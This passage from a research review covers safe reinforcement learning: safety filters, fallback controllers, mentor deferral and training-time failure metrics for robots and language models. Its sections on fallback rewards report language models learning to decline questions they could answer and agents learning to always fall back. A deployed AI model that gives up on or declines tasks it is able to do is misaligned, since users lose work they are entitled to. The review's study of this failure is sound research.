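The filter also made training much safer. With it, the drone violated a limit on 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% for the agent trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for violations. Agents trained with only the penalty still broke a limit on at least 67% of steps. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the agents, none broke any limits with the filter on, but all of them did with it off.

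These results are compatible because the 0.22% describes what the drone did after the filter had corrected the agent's proposals. The agent could propose unsafe actions throughout training while the drone hardly ever carried one out. The task also encouraged unsafe proposals, because the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so following the path exactly meant leaving the area. The few remaining violations occurred because the filter treated the limits as slightly flexible so that it could always find an action.

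Returns with the filter off depended heavily on the size of the penalty:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The agent with the highest return under the filter could barely follow the path without it. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 reduced the return by 1.6% with the filter on and preserved almost all of it, on average, with the filter off. Larger penalties also reduced violations in unfiltered flight but did not eliminate them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the filter permanently, in which case depending on it does no harm unless it fails.

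Failure in this experiment depended on the drone's state. Every flight lasted a fixed time, so the drone could fall behind its path but could not fail by missing a time limit.

### Correcting the gradient and copying good recoveries

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) modified PPO to account for the fallback's share of control. Their fallback takes over when a walking robot's height or tilt leaves a safe region around its normal upright position, and returns control when the robot is back inside. The region starts small and widens during training, so the agent gradually takes on harder situations.

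Their update uses the return of the whole episode but adjusts only the actions that the agent chose:

$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{s_t \in \mathcal R\}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right) r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $\mathcal R$ is the safe region, $r(\tau)$ is the return of the episode and $J^{\text{mix}}$ is the expected return when the agent and fallback share control. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to change the parameters. The probability of an episode is the product of the agent's action probabilities, the fallback's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities. Only the agent's action probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the others drop out of the gradient.

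The proof applies only when the state alone determines whether the agent or the fallback is in control. It does not cover the docking and drone experiments, where the fallbacks responded to the agent's proposed action. With those fallbacks, changing the agent's policy also changes how often they intervene.

Crediting the proposed action should only add noise to the basic form of the gradient, although Daneshmand and colleagues also describe it as a source of bias in on-policy learning. While the fallback is in control, the agent's proposals don't affect what happens, so their contributions to the gradient cancel out on average. Crediting the executed action does not produce this cancellation.

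Leaving out the fallback's steps does not teach the agent what to do outside the safe region. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore add an imitation term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{imitate}} = -\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{t:\,s_t \notin \mathcal R} \sigma_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The sum covers the $N$ steps on which the fallback acted, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. The factor $\sigma_t$ is 1 if the intervention brought the robot back to the safe region and 0 if the robot fell, so the agent learns to copy only the fallback's successful recoveries. The method also improves the agent's value estimates by calculating the value of a recovery from how it ended.

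They tested the method on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane; Ant, a four-legged robot; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The table gives average falls over 10 training runs, and the last two columns include the falls that occurred while the fallback itself was learning:

| Robot | PPO | SafeExplorer | Reduction | Falls in training the fallback | Reduction including these |
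|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15.3 | 255 times | 168 | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 17,723 | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 5,469 | 2.8 times |

SafeExplorer's final reward matched or exceeded PPO's on every robot. The larger reductions apply only if a fallback is already available. If 40 training runs shared one fallback, its training would be spread across them, and the reductions would be 200-fold, 29-fold and 18-fold. Training the fallback also took between 3 and 10 million simulated steps.

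For a single run, constrained policy optimisation, a CMDP algorithm that needs no fallback, may be safer. On Ant it fell 838 times, compared with 18,589 for SafeExplorer and its fallback together, but it earned less than half the reward (1,153 against 2,698). On Go1 it fell more often than ordinary PPO.

With SafeExplorer, the HalfCheetah and Ant agents became largely independent of the fallback, which had almost stopped intervening by the end of training. With the fallback switched off in testing, the Ant agent earned a reward of 3,124 and fell 90 times, while a PPO agent earned 299 and fell 939 times. On Go1, the fallback still controlled about 5% of steps at the end of training, and the agent's reward was lower without it.

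The improvement on Ant came mainly from imitating only successful recoveries. SafeExplorer reached a target reward of 2,250 in all 10 runs, but versions without this selective imitation reached it in at most two. Correcting the gradient alone was not enough. On HalfCheetah, the version with only that change had the lowest reward of any tested.

### When the fallback is unreliable

The Ant robot also had the weakest fallback, which failed in 8.7% of its interventions. Daneshmand and colleagues adapted two earlier methods to use the same fallback within PPO. One credited the agent's proposed action even when the fallback overrode it, and the other did the same but subtracted 1 point for each overridden step. Agents trained with these methods fell about 52,000 and 55,000 times respectively, compared with 37,600 for PPO with no fallback. The agents using the fallback did not learn to avoid states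 from which it often failed to recover.

SafeExplorer also failed when its fallback was bad enough. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO and kept the agent from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a fallback before task training by starting it in states that would otherwise end in a fall and counting how often it saves the robot. In the Walker2D tests, this count predicted how useful the fallback would be, but the return from the fallback's own training did not.

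### Practising against the clock

None of these experiments used a fallback to prevent timeouts, and SafeExplorer's count of falls excludes episodes that reached the time limit. However, the docking results show that guarding against crashes can take time. The unpenalised PPO agents with the predefined safe set averaged about 349 steps per episode with the fallback and 230 without it. The override penalty slowed agents further, to an average of 703 steps even without the fallback, so a limit of 500 would probably have made most of their dockings late.

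Penalised SAC agents in the same task docked in fewer than 1% of episodes and ran for almost the full 1,000 steps, so nearly all their failures were probably timeouts. The fallback was not the main cause of these failures, because SAC agents trained with neither a fallback nor a penalty also failed to dock. Hamilton and colleagues note that the reward values came from a design intended for PPO.

The rest of the argument about deadlines is inference. Suppose the delivery robot is eight cells from its destination with ten steps left, so it has two steps to spare. Its fallback heads straight for the destination, but each move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the robot where it is. If the fallback takes over with four cells to go, its chance of being late depends on the time it has left:

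| Spare steps at hand-over | Chance of being late |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 8.1% |
| 0 | 34.4% |

If the fallback takes over when two spare steps remain, it controls the whole journey and the agent gets no practice. If it takes over when one remains, the agent keeps control only until it wastes a step. The agent can then learn to complete a journey without delays, but it never practises finishing after one, so it would be unprepared for a single wasted step without the fallback. If the fallback takes over when no spare steps remain, the agent gets that practice, but the fallback misses more than a third of the deadlines it takes on from four cells away.

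A designer could start with an early hand-over and move it later as the agent improves, as SafeExplorer does when it widens its safe region. The agent would then practice under time pressure once it makes fewer mistakes. In a simulator, some episodes could also start close to the destination with little time left and no fallback.

SafeExplorer's gradient should still apply if the agent's position and the time left determine when the fallback takes over, because both are part of the time-augmented state. But the test for imitation would have to change. SafeExplorer copies a recovery if the robot regains its balance, however long that takes, and the average recovery on Ant lasted 159 steps. With a 300-step limit, one such recovery would use more than half the time, and the agent could learn to copy it even if it made the robot late. A better test would be whether the robot reached its destination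 before the deadline.

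## Why can rewarding a fallback make an agent stop trying?

An agent can also learn to choose the fallback itself, without a separate policy that takes over. Suppose the delivery robot may hand its parcel to a human courier, and the designer values this less than an on-time delivery by the robot but more than a late one. Early in training, the robot makes only one delivery in five on time. It may learn to hand over every parcel and so never get the practice it needs to deliver on time.

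Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, study this problem with three rewards:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{success} \\ c & \text{fallback} \\ 0 & \text{error} \end{cases} \qquad 0 < c < 1$$

If an attempt succeeds with probability $q$, it earns $q$ on average, while falling back earns $c$. An agent that maximises expected reward should therefore try when $q > c$ and fall back otherwise. With $c = 0.4$, the novice robot is right to hand over its parcels, because its $q$ is only 0.2. But $q$ reflects the robot's present skill, which can improve only if the robot keeps trying.

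### An easy square next to a hard maze

Arora and colleagues built a test called SafeMaze, in which an agent moves through a maze on a 15-by-15 grid. Reaching the goal is a success. A clear passage leads from the start to a designated safe square, and reaching that square is a fallback. Hitting a wall or failing to finish within 50 steps is an error, so errors include both state-based failures and timeouts. Every maze has a route to the goal that takes no more than 50 steps. The policy is a small neural network that had already learned a little from examples of routes to the goal and to the safe square.

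They trained it with two common policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely if it led to more reward than other attempts at the same task. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others. GRPO also divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. With $c = 0.4$, both methods produced an agent that went to the safe square every time, within a few updates. The outcome with RLOO depended on $c$:

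| Fallback reward | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | It stopped using the safe square and made many errors |
| 0.2 | It sometimes reached the goal, but soon stopped improving and mostly fell back |
| 0.3 and every higher value tested | It always fell back |

The agent's initial success rate was close to 0.2, which explains why the behaviour changed around that value. Since every maze was solvable, the agents that always fell back gave up on tasks they could have learned to do. The results count wall collisions and timeouts together, so they do not show how many errors came from the 50-step limit.

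At $c = 0.4$, success fell to zero with every strength of entropy bonus that Arora and colleagues tried. With RLOO and the strongest bonus, the agent always made errors instead of always falling back.

### Why the agent cannot find its way back

A policy with only three possible outcomes shows the mechanism. A softmax turns three adjustable numbers, called logits, into probabilities that sum to 1. If outcome $o$ has probability $p_o$ and reward $r_o$, and the average reward is $\bar r$, the gradient of expected reward on that outcome's logit is

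$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_o} = p_o\,(r_o - \bar r)$$

The factor $p_o$ causes the trouble, because rare outcomes get small updates however good they are. Take $c = 0.4$ and an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, falls back 30% of the time and otherwise fails. Its average reward is $0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.17$. Success beats this average by 0.83 and falling back beats it by only 0.23, but falling back happens six times as often and gets the larger update:

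| | Success | Fallback | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability early in training | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Gradient of expected reward | 0.042 | 0.069 | −0.111 |
| Probability near collapse | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Gradient of expected reward | 0.006 | −0.002 | −0.004 |
| Gradient of the logarithmic objective | 0.594 | −0.584 | −0.010 |

Near collapse, the success gradient still points the right way, but it is only a seventh of its earlier size. Arora and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their first proposition assumes a softmax policy, episodes of at most $H$ steps, and logits whose gradients never exceed some size $B$. As the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, the gradient of expected reward then shrinks at least in proportion to the probability of everything else:

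$$\|\nabla_\theta J_{\text{PG}}\| \le 2HB\,(1 - p_o)$$

This explains why an agent stays near the fallback, but not why it gets there. With exact gradients, the three-outcome agent would drift towards falling back, slow down, and eventually recover, because the success gradient is always positive. A real agent estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts. If 1% of attempts succeed, a batch of 64 contains no success 53% of the time, and a batch of 16 contains none 85% of the time. If every attempt in a batch falls back, the batch doesn't change the policy.

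A real agent also uses the same network for easy and hard tasks. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse language models that score 1 for a right answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. This is the same rule on another scale, with $\lambda = c/(1-c)$. They prove that a model with a separate adjustable number for each question does not collapse under ordinary policy gradient. In their analysis, a model collapses only if it can choose to decline, answering everything loses points on average, and the decision to answer depends on one limited signal shared by all questions. Training on hard questions then makes the model less likely to answer easy ones.

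An experiment tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using questions it could nearly always answer. Within ten updates, the median probability that it would answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had kept its ability but stopped using it. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000.

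Developers commonly add a regulariser, a term that penalises a language model for departing from its original behaviour. It did not prevent the collapse, even though the original model answered almost everything. Che and colleagues show that the regulariser's gradient contains the same vanishing factor as the reward gradient, so both disappear as the model stops answering. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 updates before the model recovered. Collapse can therefore be temporary, but a developer with a smaller training budget would not see the recovery.

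*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same "abstention trap" with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, which correspond to $c = 0.5$. Early in training, many groups of attempts contained only wrong answers and refusals, so the refusals had the highest reward in the group and training reinforced them. With a batch size of 64, the model soon declined every question. The trap is not inevitable, since one model in the paper trained with the same fixed rewards still answered 46% of questions on the main test. Neither set of question-answering experiments involved a time limit.

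### Replacing probabilities with logarithms

Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, keeps the order of the three outcomes but changes what training maximises. Expected reward can be split into two parts:

$$p_S + c\,p_F = (1-c)\,p_S + c\,(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success, fallback and error. The first part rewards succeeding, and the second rewards avoiding errors in either way. GracefulRL replaces each probability with its logarithm:

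$$J_{\log} = (1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

As success becomes rare, $\log p_S$ falls without limit, so the agent faces a growing penalty for settling for the fallback. The formula counts only success at $c = 0$ and only avoiding errors at $c = 1$. It is a special case of the objective in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which draws a reward threshold at random between 0 and 1 and maximises the expected logarithm of the chance of exceeding it. The threshold falls below $c$ with probability $c$, in which case a fallback is enough to exceed it, and otherwise only success exceeds it.

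The derivative of $\log p_S$ is the derivative of $p_S$ divided by $p_S$, which cancels the factor that made the updates small. Let $g_o$ be the average direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make outcome $o$ more likely. The two gradients are

$$\nabla J_{\text{PG}} = (1-c)\,p_S\,g_S - c\,p_E\,g_E, \qquad \nabla J_{\log} = (1-c)\,g_S - c\,\frac{p_E}{1-p_E}\,g_E$$

In the three-outcome example near collapse, the success gradient rises from 0.006 to 0.594, about a hundredfold.

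The second proposition states that the size of the gradient of $J_{\log}$ stays between two positive limits as the probability of falling back or of making an error approaches 1. It needs the assumptions of the first proposition and one more, which has two parts. When the agent almost always falls back, $g_S$ must not shrink to zero, so some change to the parameters must still make success more likely. When the agent almost always makes an error, $g_S$ and $g_F$ must not cancel out in any mixture the objective can produce. The three-outcome softmax satisfies both conditions, but a neural network might not.

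Both propositions describe exact gradients, so the method can still fail when gradients are estimated from sampled attempts. GracefulRL divides the weight on success among the successful attempts in a batch, so a single success gets as much weight as ten would get in total. If the batch contains no success, there is nothing to weight. In SafeMaze with $c = 0.8$, GracefulRL collapsed to the fallback with 16 or 32 attempts per update and kept some success only with 64. Arora and colleagues also add a small constant to the divisors, which makes updates less erratic but introduces some bias.

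The logarithms also change which policy is best. Suppose the agent can choose only how often to attempt a task on which its attempts succeed with probability $q$. Under expected reward, it should never try if $q < c$. Maximising $J_{\log}$ instead gives an attempt rate of

$$\frac{1-c}{1-q} \quad \text{when } q < c$$

and an attempt every time when $q \ge c$. With $c = 0.4$ and $q = 0.2$, the agent would try 75% of the time and fail at 60% of its tasks. On any task that it cannot do reliably enough, its error rate would be exactly $1-c$. The agent keeps practising, but a designer who deploys it accepts errors that the original rewards would have ruled out. Batches without any successes soften this effect, because they only favour falling back over failing.

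### Comparisons with other methods

Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with two stronger methods on SafeMaze. Online reward tuning sets the fallback reward to a fraction of the agent's current success rate, so the reward rises as the agent improves. Delightful Policy Gradient changes the updates to help an agent leave poor policies it follows almost every time. After 20,000 updates and across three random seeds, GracefulRL reached the goal more often than either method and had a lower error rate.

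Reward tuning had the opposite fault when used to train language models on mathematics. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had almost stopped declining problems by about update 260. The 4-billion-parameter model at first declined about 30% of them, then abruptly stopped around update 850. This is probably because the rule always sets the fallback reward below the average reward, so on average training discourages falling back.

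GracefulRL trained each model on five values of $c$ at once and added an instruction to each problem to match the value. At $c = 0$ the instruction was to always attempt an answer, and at $c = 0.8$ it was to be careful and avoid guessing. A correct answer counted as a success, "I don't know" as a fallback and a wrong answer as an error. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger model's error rate fell from 79.1% at $c = 0$ to 8.9% at $c = 0.8$, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model answered every problem at $c = 0$, its success rate fell from about 21% to 18%, and about two-thirds of the answers it gave at $c = 0.8$ were correct.

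The 79.1% comes from a model instructed to answer even when unsure, so part of the reduction comes from changing the instruction. But the model still had to learn which problems to decline, and it did so without labels marking the hard ones. With RLOO at $c = 0.4$, the smaller model failed to learn this and ended up declining every training problem. GracefulRL reached 21% success and 58% fallback on the same data.

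Arora and colleagues also tested RLCR, which trains a model to give a confidence score with each answer. The developer then discards answers below a chosen confidence. GracefulRL again had more successes at lower error rates, but analysis by Che and colleagues suggests that the version of RLCR tested was not the best one. It gave equal weight to correctness and accurate confidence, whereas Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight. They show that with equal weights, training can stall with a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence. Consistent with this, the smaller model in Arora and colleagues' test reported only confidences of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on the training data.

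Training on confidence scores has another drawback for a robot, which must attempt every task during training and so experiences every failure. Arora and colleagues also point out that a confidence score for one final answer does not specify what an agent should do partway through a series of irreversible moves.

### When running out of time is the fallback

They used Minesweeper to test such a series. A language model uncovers cells on a six-by-six board that hides six mines, and sees how many turns remain. Clearing all the safe cells is a success, uncovering a mine or making an invalid move is an error, and running out of turns is a fallback. An agent can therefore avoid risk by selecting the same already uncovered cell until the game ends, and receive $c$.

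This reverses the rule in SafeMaze, where running out of time was an error. The table shows Arora and colleagues' results on 500 boards with a 12-turn limit. The last two columns are calculated from their figures, and the final column counts a timeout as a failure. MaxRL trains on the logarithm of success alone.

| Method | $c$ | Success | Error | Ran out of turns | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
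| MaxRL | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% | 32.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% | 34.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% | 22.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% | 26.4% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

RLOO's agent ranks safest in the error column but worst in the last column, because it never finished a game. GracefulRL with $c = 0.5$ does best on both success and total failures, so its advantage does not depend on how we classify timeouts. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid mines kept the agent in winnable positions. However, each setting had only one training run, and success does not rise steadily with $c$, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

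The MaxRL agent made most of its errors in the second half of the game. With few turns left and no reward for surviving, a risky move was its only chance of earning anything. Rewarding the agent for safely running out of time removes this incentive to take risks, but it does so by making a missed deadline acceptable.

### Who sets the value of falling back

The choice of $c$ is a judgement about what the outcomes are worth. If $u_S$, $u_F$ and $u_E$ are the values of success, fallback and error on any scale, the matching reward is

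$$c = \frac{u_F - u_E}{u_S - u_E}$$

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel on time, 4 for handing it to the courier and −20 for delivering it late. Then $c = 24/30 = 0.8$, and the robot should keep a parcel only if it is at least 80% sure of arriving in time.

Researchers often choose the fallback reward for other reasons. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats it as a setting that controls how often a language model declines, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also leaves it to be tuned. With ordinary policy gradient, the designer has a strong reason to lower it. A novice robot that succeeds 20% of the time would stop trying if the fallback reward were 0.8, so the designer might train it at 0.1. The finished robot would then keep parcels that it had only a one-in-five chance of delivering on time.

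Other methods adjust the reward to the difficulty of each question. *TIAR* (2026) points out that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 imply that a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. It instead uses a reward for declining that grows as the model's estimated success rate falls. Gao and colleagues penalise declining as heavily as a wrong answer if any of the model's sampled attempts at the question was right, and reward it if none was. On their main test, one model gave more correct answers than with fixed rewards (42.7% against 34.9%), but also more wrong ones (16.7% against 11.5%). Penalising declining after even one lucky attempt keeps the model trying, but it ignores how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

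### When falling back still misses the deadline

If retreating to a safe square is as bad as arriving late, then $u_F = u_E$ and $c = 0$, so the agent gains nothing by falling back. A positive $c$ makes sense if the alternative to retreating is worse than lateness, such as a collision, or if someone else can still finish the job. When the alternative is worse than lateness, the designer should report timeouts separately, since an agent that always retreats has an error rate of zero.

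In the second case, the value of falling back depends on the time left. Suppose the courier needs five steps to deliver the parcel from wherever the robot is. A handover with five or more of the ten steps left gets the parcel there on time, so it might deserve a reward of 0.8, but a handover with four left gets it there late and deserves nothing. If the robot on the bonus route discovers a delay at step 4, it can still hand over in time, but at step 7 it is too late.

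A fixed $c$ would reward both handovers equally, so the robot could learn to carry on until it was certain to be late and then collect the fallback reward. The designer can avoid this by making the reward depend on the time-augmented state, or by giving it only if the parcel arrives on time. The robot would then have to predict delays early enough to act on them. Arora and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because their fallback gives the same reward no matter when the agent reaches it.

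### Yielding to a mentor without a reward

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) avoids the incentive to give up by not rewarding the fallback. Its theoretical agent considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with simpler descriptions. Rewards in the real environment lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's assumptions also allow for a very bad reward of $-L$. After long experience of good rewards, the agent could lose far more from a novel plan than it could gain.

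The agent predicts its average discounted reward on a scale from $-L$ to 1. Whenever this prediction is −1 or lower, a trusted mentor chooses the next action. If the agent assigns probability $f$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its prediction is at most $1 - (L+1)f$, so the mentor takes over once $f$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is 2% when $L = 99$. The mentor also takes control at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from the mentor's actions.

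The agent plans as though it will never yield, so handing over control earns it nothing. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove a limit on how often low predictions trigger a handover. If real rewards are never negative and the agent initially gives the true environment a weight of $w$, the expected number of such steps is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

With $L = 99$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 1/1{,}000$, this comes to about 68,000 steps over the agent's lifetime. Because this number is finite, the agent cannot end up always deferring. Another theorem shows that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor at almost every time step.

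The safety result concerns events that a short computer program can recognise. If the shortest such program for an event is $K$ bits long and $L \ge 2^{K+C}$ for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own policy never triggers the event before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the program doubles the $L$ required, and a larger $L$ makes the agent more cautious. The result protects people only if the mentors are safe, and it rules out harmless new events as well as dangerous ones. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent cannot be computed exactly, and they report no experiments.

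The guarantee gives less protection against missed deadlines than it appears to. A short program can recognise a missed deadline, so the result applies. But suppose the agent's own policy wastes nine of the ten steps, and the goal is still five cells away. Every possible last action misses the deadline, so the agent's prediction drops and the mentor takes the last step. The mentor has formally triggered the failure, so the guarantee holds even though the parcel is late. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge the general difficulty, noting that each mentor inherits the results of earlier actions by other policies.

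Defining the event as the moment when the goal goes out of reach would make the handover happen earlier, so the agent's own policy could not be the first to waste the last spare step. However, the program that recognises this event has to include the shortest travel time from every position, which makes it longer and raises the $L$ required. The mentor would also take over with no time to spare.

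## How do safe and return-maximising agents differ during training?

Two agents can learn equally good policies but fail very different numbers of times during training. A return-maximising agent may fail because it does not yet know which actions lead to failure, or because its reward gives it no reason to avoid them. A safe agent has a reason to avoid failure from the start, but it may not yet know which actions lead to failure either.

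### What to measure over training

Suppose two delivery robots each make 1,000 practice deliveries, and both finish with a policy that is never late. The first robot was late for its first 200 deliveries and then always on time, while the second was late for one delivery in five until almost the end. Both finish with about the same total number of failures, so only the recent failure rate during training shows that the first robot became reliable early.

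Three other quantities help explain such records. Return indicates how much reward an agent gave up to avoid failing. Time to goal shows its margin, since a robot that always arrives at step 10 has the same failure record as one that always arrives at step 6. If a controller or fallback can step in, the share of steps on which it does so indicates how much of the safety comes from the agent itself. In the filter experiment, for example, the drone hardly ever broke a limit during training, but its agent broke limits as soon as the filter was off.

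*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, which introduced Safety Gym, proposed three measures: the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of steps. In its experiments, every episode lasted 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25, so a cost rate of 0.025 meant that the average cost of a training episode equalled the limit.

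They preferred the cost rate because it counts every unsafe step, including those within the limit, and allows comparison between training runs of different lengths. They also acknowledged that averaging over a long run can hide a bad start, and that a run that swings between safe and dangerous behaviour can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

Ray and colleagues used these measures to compare five algorithms on 18 tasks. PPO and TRPO, a closely related algorithm, received no information about costs. The Lagrangian versions adjusted a penalty as training went on, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) calculated a new penalty weight at every update. The table gives each result as a multiple of PPO's:

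| Algorithm | Return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The return-maximising agents earned more by taking unsafe actions, and nothing in their reward discouraged this. The Lagrangian agents roughly kept to the cost limit but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. With a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost rate 78% below PPO's and an average return of about zero. Because the reward included points for moving towards the goal, that return means the agent made almost no progress. If failure had meant missing a deadline, this agent would have had one of the worst safety records in the comparison instead of one of the best.

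A cost rate also treats ten one-step violations the same as one violation that lasts ten steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) therefore proposes measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. It calculates this separately for each third of training, using the worst tenth of the batches of episodes.

The main test was a small two-dimensional task in which the most rewarding spot lies inside a forbidden zone. On three of its four levels, the on-policy agents' longest violations became shorter as training went on. The off-policy agents' longest violations did not shorten consistently. On the two hardest levels, one off-policy agent had no violations in tests after training, even though its longest violations in the last third of training filled more than half an episode.

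However, the new measure can favour an agent that ignores the limit. On the three levels where an agent could enter the zone, the TRPO-Lagrangian agent learned to walk through it, at a cost of about 9 per episode against a limit of 5. It still had the lowest, and therefore best, score of the five agents on the new measure in the last third of training, because nine steps are only 18% of a 50-step episode. The older measure, cost rate, did reveal the problem, as this agent's rate was the highest of the five.

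*Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues, 2026) reports return, total cost during training, and the ratio of the two. The ratio is convenient for ranking agents but hides the number of failures. An agent with a return of 100 and one failure has the same ratio as an agent with a return of 1,000 and ten failures.

None of these measures suits a deadline without changes. A missed deadline takes up a single step, so the longest run of unsafe steps is always one. The cost rate is misleading when episodes end on arrival. Suppose two robots each miss 20% of their 10-step deadlines, and one takes 2 steps when it succeeds while the other takes 9. Their episodes last 3.6 and 9.2 steps on average, which gives cost rates of 0.056 and 0.022. The quick robot appears more than twice as dangerous, although both are equally reliable. A better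 measure for deadlines is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts.

### Failures in the first 100 episodes

Tian and colleagues counted failures per episode when they compared RL-AR, which mixes a safe controller's actions with those of a SAC agent, with five other methods. One was the controller on its own, which never learns. Another was residual policy learning (RPL), which starts from the controller's action and adds a learned correction. SEditor trains a second network to edit unsafe actions. The table gives the average number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, over five runs:

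| Method | Simple glucose task | Complex glucose task | Chemical reactor | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RPL | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| SEditor | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |
| CPO | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| SAC | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

Failure in all four tasks meant leaving a safe range, so the table contains no timeouts.

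RL-AR also began with a controller that already worked. SAC failed in an average of 67.8 of the first 100 episodes across the four tasks. RPL, which starts from the controller but lacks RL-AR's gradual hand-over, failed in 5.2. Starting from the controller therefore removed about 92% of the failures, and mixing the actions removed the rest. Five runs of 100 episodes without a failure are strong evidence, but if RL-AR failed once in 1,000 episodes on average, it would still have about a 61% chance of completing all 500 episodes in any one task without a failure.

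Tian and colleagues describe SAC as disregarding safety, but the reward in each task included a penalty of at least 10,000 points for leaving the safe range. SAC therefore had a strong incentive to avoid failure, and failed because it had not yet learned how. In the Safety Gym comparison, by contrast, PPO and TRPO lost no reward for unsafe behaviour. Tian and colleagues' experiment compares agents with and without prior knowledge more than agents with different aims.

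To make the comparison fairer, Tian and colleagues also trained SAC, CPO and SEditor in a simulator built from the controller's inaccurate model before moving them to the real task. This reduced their failures, but only SEditor in the simple glucose task stopped failing entirely. A policy that is safe in the model can be unsafe in the real system, and the agent can find this out only by acting. RL-AR's controller used the same inaccurate model, but it replanned from the real state at every step, so it could correct for some of the model's errors.

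RL-AR's return rose unevenly, falling below that of the controller alone in a few early episodes of the reactor and cart tasks. Tian and colleagues suggest that the agent had reached states it had little experience of and overestimated the return from its own actions there. The controller still had most of the weight in those states, so the agent lost some return without failing.

After training, RL-AR controlled all four systems better than the fixed controller, with faster responses and smaller lasting errors. Its return per step was about the same as SAC's in the cart task and higher in the other three. The early caution therefore did not lower its return in the long run, probably because safety and return required similar behaviour. For example, keeping glucose close to its target also keeps it away from the dangerous extremes.

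Tian and colleagues ran two further comparisons on the simple glucose task. In the first, they replaced the separate mixing weight for each state with a single weight for all states. Both versions handed control to the learning agent after about the same number of steps, but return improved much more steadily with separate weights. In the second, they replaced SAC with TD3, a similar algorithm without an entropy bonus. Return then rose more slowly and reached a lower level. SAC's entropy bonus may partly make up for the exploration lost through mixing.

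### Learning the cost of failure by failing

CPO and SEditor are designed to be safe, but they failed almost as often as SAC in the reactor task and somewhat more often than SAC in the complex glucose task. A constraint on expected cost can guide an agent only once the agent can estimate that cost, and without a model or earlier data, it has to learn the estimate from its own failures.

Ray and colleagues' agents completed 30 episodes between updates with the simpler robots. If a constrained agent does the same and its current policy fails 1% of the time, a batch contains no failures 74% of the time. The estimated cost is then zero, and the policy appears to meet any limit. If the policy fails nearly every time, the agent learns this from the first batch, but only after about 30 failures.

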